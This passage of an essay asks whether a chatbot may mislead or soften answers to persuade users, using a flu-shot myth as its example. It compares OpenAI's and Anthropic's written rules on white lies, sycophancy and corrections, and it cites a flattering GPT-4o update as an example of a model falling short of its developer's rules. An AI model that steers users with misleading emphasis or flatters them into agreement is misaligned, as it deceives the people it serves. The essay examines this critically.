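A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, can reply that respecting people's judgment is valuable mainly because it usually makes their lives go better. If a misleading answer persuaded someone to get a vaccine that kept them out of the hospital, it would be strange to tell them the plain answer would have been kinder. Every answer also influences people. A chatbot has to put something first and leave something out, so the line between presenting facts helpfully and managing the user may not be sharp. The number of users can be a reason for softening answers as well as against it, since a policy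 that worked slightly better would help a great many people.

This reply is partly reasonable. Every answer involves emphasis, but not all of it is equally misleading, and the disclosure test still separates acceptable from misleading emphasis in most cases. A consequentialist also has to count the times the chatbot is wrong. A user or their doctor may notice a mistake if the chatbot gives its reasons plainly, but a chatbot that has learned to steer people toward whatever it takes to be true will steer them just as skillfully when it is mistaken.

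For the flu shot, the two views lead to the same answer, because the evidence doesn't show that misleading people corrects them better. If a good trial found that a hedged answer led to substantially more vaccinations, a strict consequentialist might accept that answer, while someone who objects to deception in principle would not. The trial would measure the effect of the misleading answer, but it couldn't settle whether a company is entitled to give it.

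### The developers' written rules

In most cases, OpenAI and Anthropic both rule out persuasiveness as a reason to give a softened or validating answer, but their rules differ in how firm they are and in what a correction is meant to do.

Under the October 2025 rules, OpenAI counts withholding information as lying by omission if the information "would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". It forbids white lies, such as telling someone who cheated on their girlfriend that she is sure to forgive them. On sycophancy, it says the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. The assistant may empathize with why someone holds a view but shouldn't change its position just to agree. These rules exclude the answer that agrees with the user about the flu shot and allow the one that acknowledges the fever.

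OpenAI's rules also exclude most of the hedged answer. OpenAI warns against "false neutrality or excessive qualifications" where there is no valid opposing view, and ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right one. But its rules on lying and sycophancy are defaults, which developers and users can override with explicit instructions, while its rule about delusions can't be overridden this way.

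Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) sets a stricter standard. Anthropic treats honesty as close to an absolute rule. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it talks to, which rules out white lies and false impressions created with technically true statements. The hedged flu answer fits the second category almost exactly. Anthropic lets Claude choose what to emphasize and frame things with compassion, but tells it not to flatter people, be "dishonestly diplomatic", or be deliberately vague to placate them.

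OpenAI's example of a gentle correction is less clear than its general rules. When a user says "So you know how the Earth is flat?", the recommended reply is that some people believe this but the scientific consensus is that the Earth is roughly a sphere, followed by "Why do you ask?" OpenAI's example of a violation is a reply that apologizes, refuses to endorse the claim and calls it a misconception. That reply sounds stiff and preachy, but it is the only one of the two that explicitly says the claim is wrong, and neither gives a reason.

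The recommended conversation improves when the user mentions that the horizon looks flat. The assistant says it understands why, explains that the Earth is too large for the curve to be obvious from the ground, and points out that a departing ship's hull disappears before its masts. This reply is similar to the second flu answer. People often bring up the flu myth without giving a reason, so a chatbot would do better to include the evidence in its first reply.

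If the user just insists that the Earth is flat, OpenAI has the assistant point out that scientific consensus disagrees and add that it isn't there to persuade them. This conflicts with the premise that the aim is more accurate belief. The conspiracy experiments suggest that more evidence might change some of these users' minds, but OpenAI prefers that the assistant state the facts and let the user decide. On that view, a chatbot shouldn't weaken a correction to make it more persuasive, because persuading people isn't its job.

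According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company has since revised the rules in an August 18, 2026 update that clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The flu myth is such a premise when a user mentions it in passing.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow its written rules, and *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of how well models follow their developers' specifications, cites the flattering GPT-4o update as an example of the gap. Developers also keep adjusting tone in response to users. In March 2026, OpenAI said that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant directly reflected user feedback and reduced both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". Fewer caveats should make corrections clearer, but less declarative phrasing could make them vaguer if the model no longer says "no, it can't" when a user asks whether the flu shot can cause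 flu.
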